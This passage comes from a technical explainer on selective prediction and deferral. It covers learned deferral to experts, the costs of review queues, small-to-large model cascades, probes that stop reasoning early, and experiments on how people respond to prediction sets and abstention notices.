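where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore encourages deferral only on examples like those the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the network with the lowest possible expected loss defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the network's best label. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the two outputs are 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 and 0.6/1.8 = 0.33, so the network defers.

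A developer could also train the classifier on its own, estimate both probabilities and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The cases fall into two groups, the expert classifies one of them perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. The classifier does badly on each group when trained alone, but training it together with the deferral rule can fit it to the group where the expert is weak. This advantage matters less when the developer cannot retrain a large language model, and comparing the two estimates is then the practical choice.

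Either way, the developer needs a record of how the expert answered similar questions. Learned deferral can also go wrong when one option is usually best. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a test on MMLU in which one model was the best choice for 82.2% of the questions. An existing method sent 99.6% of the questions to that model, including nearly all those for which a smaller model would have been enough.

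### The cost of review

Declined cases take longer to review than ordinary ones. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and defers about 1% of them. They estimate that people would review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for every photograph, although the researchers allow only one second for an easy one. At one second for each photograph the system handles itself and ten for each one it defers, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The system would still save about nine-tenths of that time, but the 1% it defers would account for up to a twelfth of it.

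Reviewers can also fall behind. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of delay to the deferral rule. Suppose reviewers finish one question in each period with probability μ, and each waiting question costs h per period. From their formula for the cost of clearing a queue, adding a question to b others costs an extra

h × (b + 1) / μ,

even if no more questions arrive. With h = 0.001 and μ = 0.5, this is 0.002 when the queue is empty and 0.1 when 49 questions are waiting. Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. If a review also costs 0.05, the system should defer answers with more than a 5.2% chance of error when the queue is empty, but only those above 15% when it is long. The third band in the example, with its 10% error rate, would go to reviewers on a quiet day and straight to users on a busy one.

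Loosening the threshold when reviewers are busy may minimise the total cost, but it can break a certified limit on selective risk. A developer who has promised such a limit must leave the questions reviewers don't have time for waiting or unanswered.

Saketos and colleagues also let the system learn from the reviews how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Only deferred questions get labels, so if the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, a system that relies on the observed accuracy may start accepting every answer at that level and get no more labels to correct its estimate. Their method uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. They prove that if each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the cut-off, the extra loss from having to learn these accuracies grows only with the logarithm of the number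 of questions.

### Passing questions from small models to large ones

The fallback can be a stronger model. In a cascade, a cheap model tries every question and passes on those where its confidence is low. If the cheap model costs a per question, the strong one costs b, and the cheap model answers a fraction φ of the questions, the average cost is

a + (1 − φ) × b.

A cascade sends the questions a cheap model declines to a strong model. This is cheaper than using the strong model throughout if a < φ × b, where a and b are the costs per question of the cheap and strong models and φ is the fraction of questions the cheap model answers. If the cheap model costs 5% as much as the strong one and answers 60% of the questions, the average cost per question falls to 45% of the strong model's.

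*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade, with a high-probability guarantee, for judging which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges first. If it isn't confident enough, the question goes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and the system abstains if none of them is confident enough. All three models are now several generations old.

A cascade needs a confidence score that separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the usual scores did this poorly. On one set of chatbot replies, the probability Mistral-7B assigned to its own verdict had an AUROC of 0.46, worse than chance. Jung and colleagues therefore show the model a few examples of one person's preferences, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from up to five people. They use the average probability of the winning verdict as the confidence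 score, which raised the AUROC to 0.63.

They set the thresholds by fixed-order testing with exact binomial bounds, so that the accepted verdicts should reach the target rate of agreement with people for at least 90% of calibration sets. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of two data sets, each split with 500 calibration examples. The middle row for each data set uses the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration examples, without a margin for sampling error.

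| Data set and target agreement | System | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 with no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | GPT-4 with no margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

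The cascade met its target about as often as guaranteed, with almost no loss of coverage. GPT-4 made 43.5% of the accepted verdicts on summaries and 17.5% of those on chatbot replies.

The cascade's savings depend on the baseline. Jung and colleagues report a reduction of up to 40% in the cost of calls to OpenAI's models, compared with using GPT-4 with the same number of simulated people. With five simulated people, the cascade costs 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call. Using only one reduces this to 0.66 times as much and lowers coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so most developers should prefer the cheaper version. At a lower target of 80% agreement, a cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% of the chatbot comparisons at 13% of the cost of GPT-4.

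The guarantee concerns agreement with the majority of human judges, who can themselves be wrong. The cascade also declines some comparisons, and people find these harder too. On average, 81.5% of human judges agreed with the majority on the declined comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones. A single person's verdict on a declined comparison would therefore be less reliable than usual.

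Cascades do not always help much. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, to test deferral based on a model's output. The gain was small and uncertain when every method had the same computing budget.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving an answer that the system then withholds. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system abandon the attempt while the model is still writing. At each token, a small probe on the model's hidden states estimates V, the probability that the final answer will be right. The system stops when

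V < r,

where r is the value of the fallback on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and costs 0.3 per question, r would be 0.5.

The developer trains the probe on every position in many finished solutions, labeling each position by whether the final answer was correct. The probe therefore predicts whether the final answer will be correct, not whether the current step is. The two can differ because the model may later fix an error or make a mistake after a correct step.

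Davidov and colleagues compared this rule with methods that decide whether to decline a question either before the model starts writing or at one fixed point in its answer. That point was 20 tokens in for school mathematics (GSM8K) and 100 tokens in for competition problems (OlympiadBench). The table gives accuracy on the competition problems when the system declined 90% of them.

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Best method deciding before the start | Best method deciding at 100 tokens | Stopping at any point |
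|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On school mathematics, where both models were already right 87% or 88% of the time, declining 10% of the problems raised accuracy to 92%.

Declining a problem before the model starts saves the most computation, because the model writes nothing. Stopping partway kept 63% to 86% of that saving when both methods declined 10% of the problems, and 92% to 95% when they declined 90%. If the declined solutions would have been of average length, stopping partway cuts the tokens written by about 6% to 9% at the 10% rate and 83% to 86% at the 90% rate. But at the 90% rate, Phi-3-mini would answer only ten of 100 competition problems and get about six right, although it could have solved 16.

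The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose V is 0.45, r is 0.5, and the next step will show either that the solution is very likely to work (V = 0.9) or that it has failed (V = 0), with equal probability. The rule stops, for a reward of 0.5. Writing one more step and stopping only if the solution has failed gives an average reward of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting in their theory. But waiting uses more tokens, and their reward has no separate penalty for tokens, so it doesn't capture the tradeoff between the benefit of waiting and the extra tokens used.

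The models are small, the problems have checkable answers, and the comparisons do not include scoring a finished solution, which saves no tokens but gives the scorer more information. A probe trained on one of the two problem sets still beat the other methods on the second set, which suggests that it learned more than the features of particular questions.

### How people respond to sets and abstentions

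The calculations for human reviewers assume that a person answers a declined question as they would have without the system. Experiments show that what the system displays can make their answers better or worse.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most probable answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The sets contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three but were shorter on average. People with prediction sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks, but not consistently faster.

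The benefit was greatest when the set contained only one answer. A selective system would usually answer those questions itself, so the trial gives weaker support for showing sets to people who review only the doubtful cases. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people were with any form of help. In identifying emotions, the model alone scored 67%, and people with prediction sets scored 59%. People with sets tended to do worse than people without help on several kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, though this comparison was not part of the planned analysis.

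One reason for such results may be that, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. A doctor given a set with three members cannot tell from it how much more likely one is than another, or how to combine the set with what the doctor already knows.

Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people about a deferred case. They showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs that the system had deferred, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Accuracy was 58.4% when people saw only the photograph and 61.9% when they also read that the model had deferred, perhaps because the notice made them look harder. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw its guess without the notice were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with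 50.6% under the other conditions. Photographs that were difficult for the model also tended to be difficult for people, which left them more open to its wrong guesses.

A notice of abstention had a worse effect in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. Each patient had severe breathing problems that could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The model gave a score for each illness. In one group, the system replaced the scores it classified as likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the system classified the score as likely to be wrong.

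| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice of abstention | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining prevented the unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the illness, or paid more attention to the illnesses whose scores they could see. Every clinician in this group had first confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the illness. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

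The experiment favored the system by using the known diagnoses to identify and withhold every wrong score. A real confidence score would let some through. On the other hand, clinicians are under less pressure when they answer written cases in an online survey than when they work on a ward.

All three experiments used classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review questions a language model declines. They do show that a developer should not estimate s(x), the reviewer's error rate, from records of ordinary work. The developer needs to measure it on declined questions, with reviewers using the same screen they will use in practice, and to count missed problems separately from false alarms. The wildlife results also support hiding the model's draft answer until the reviewer has given their own.
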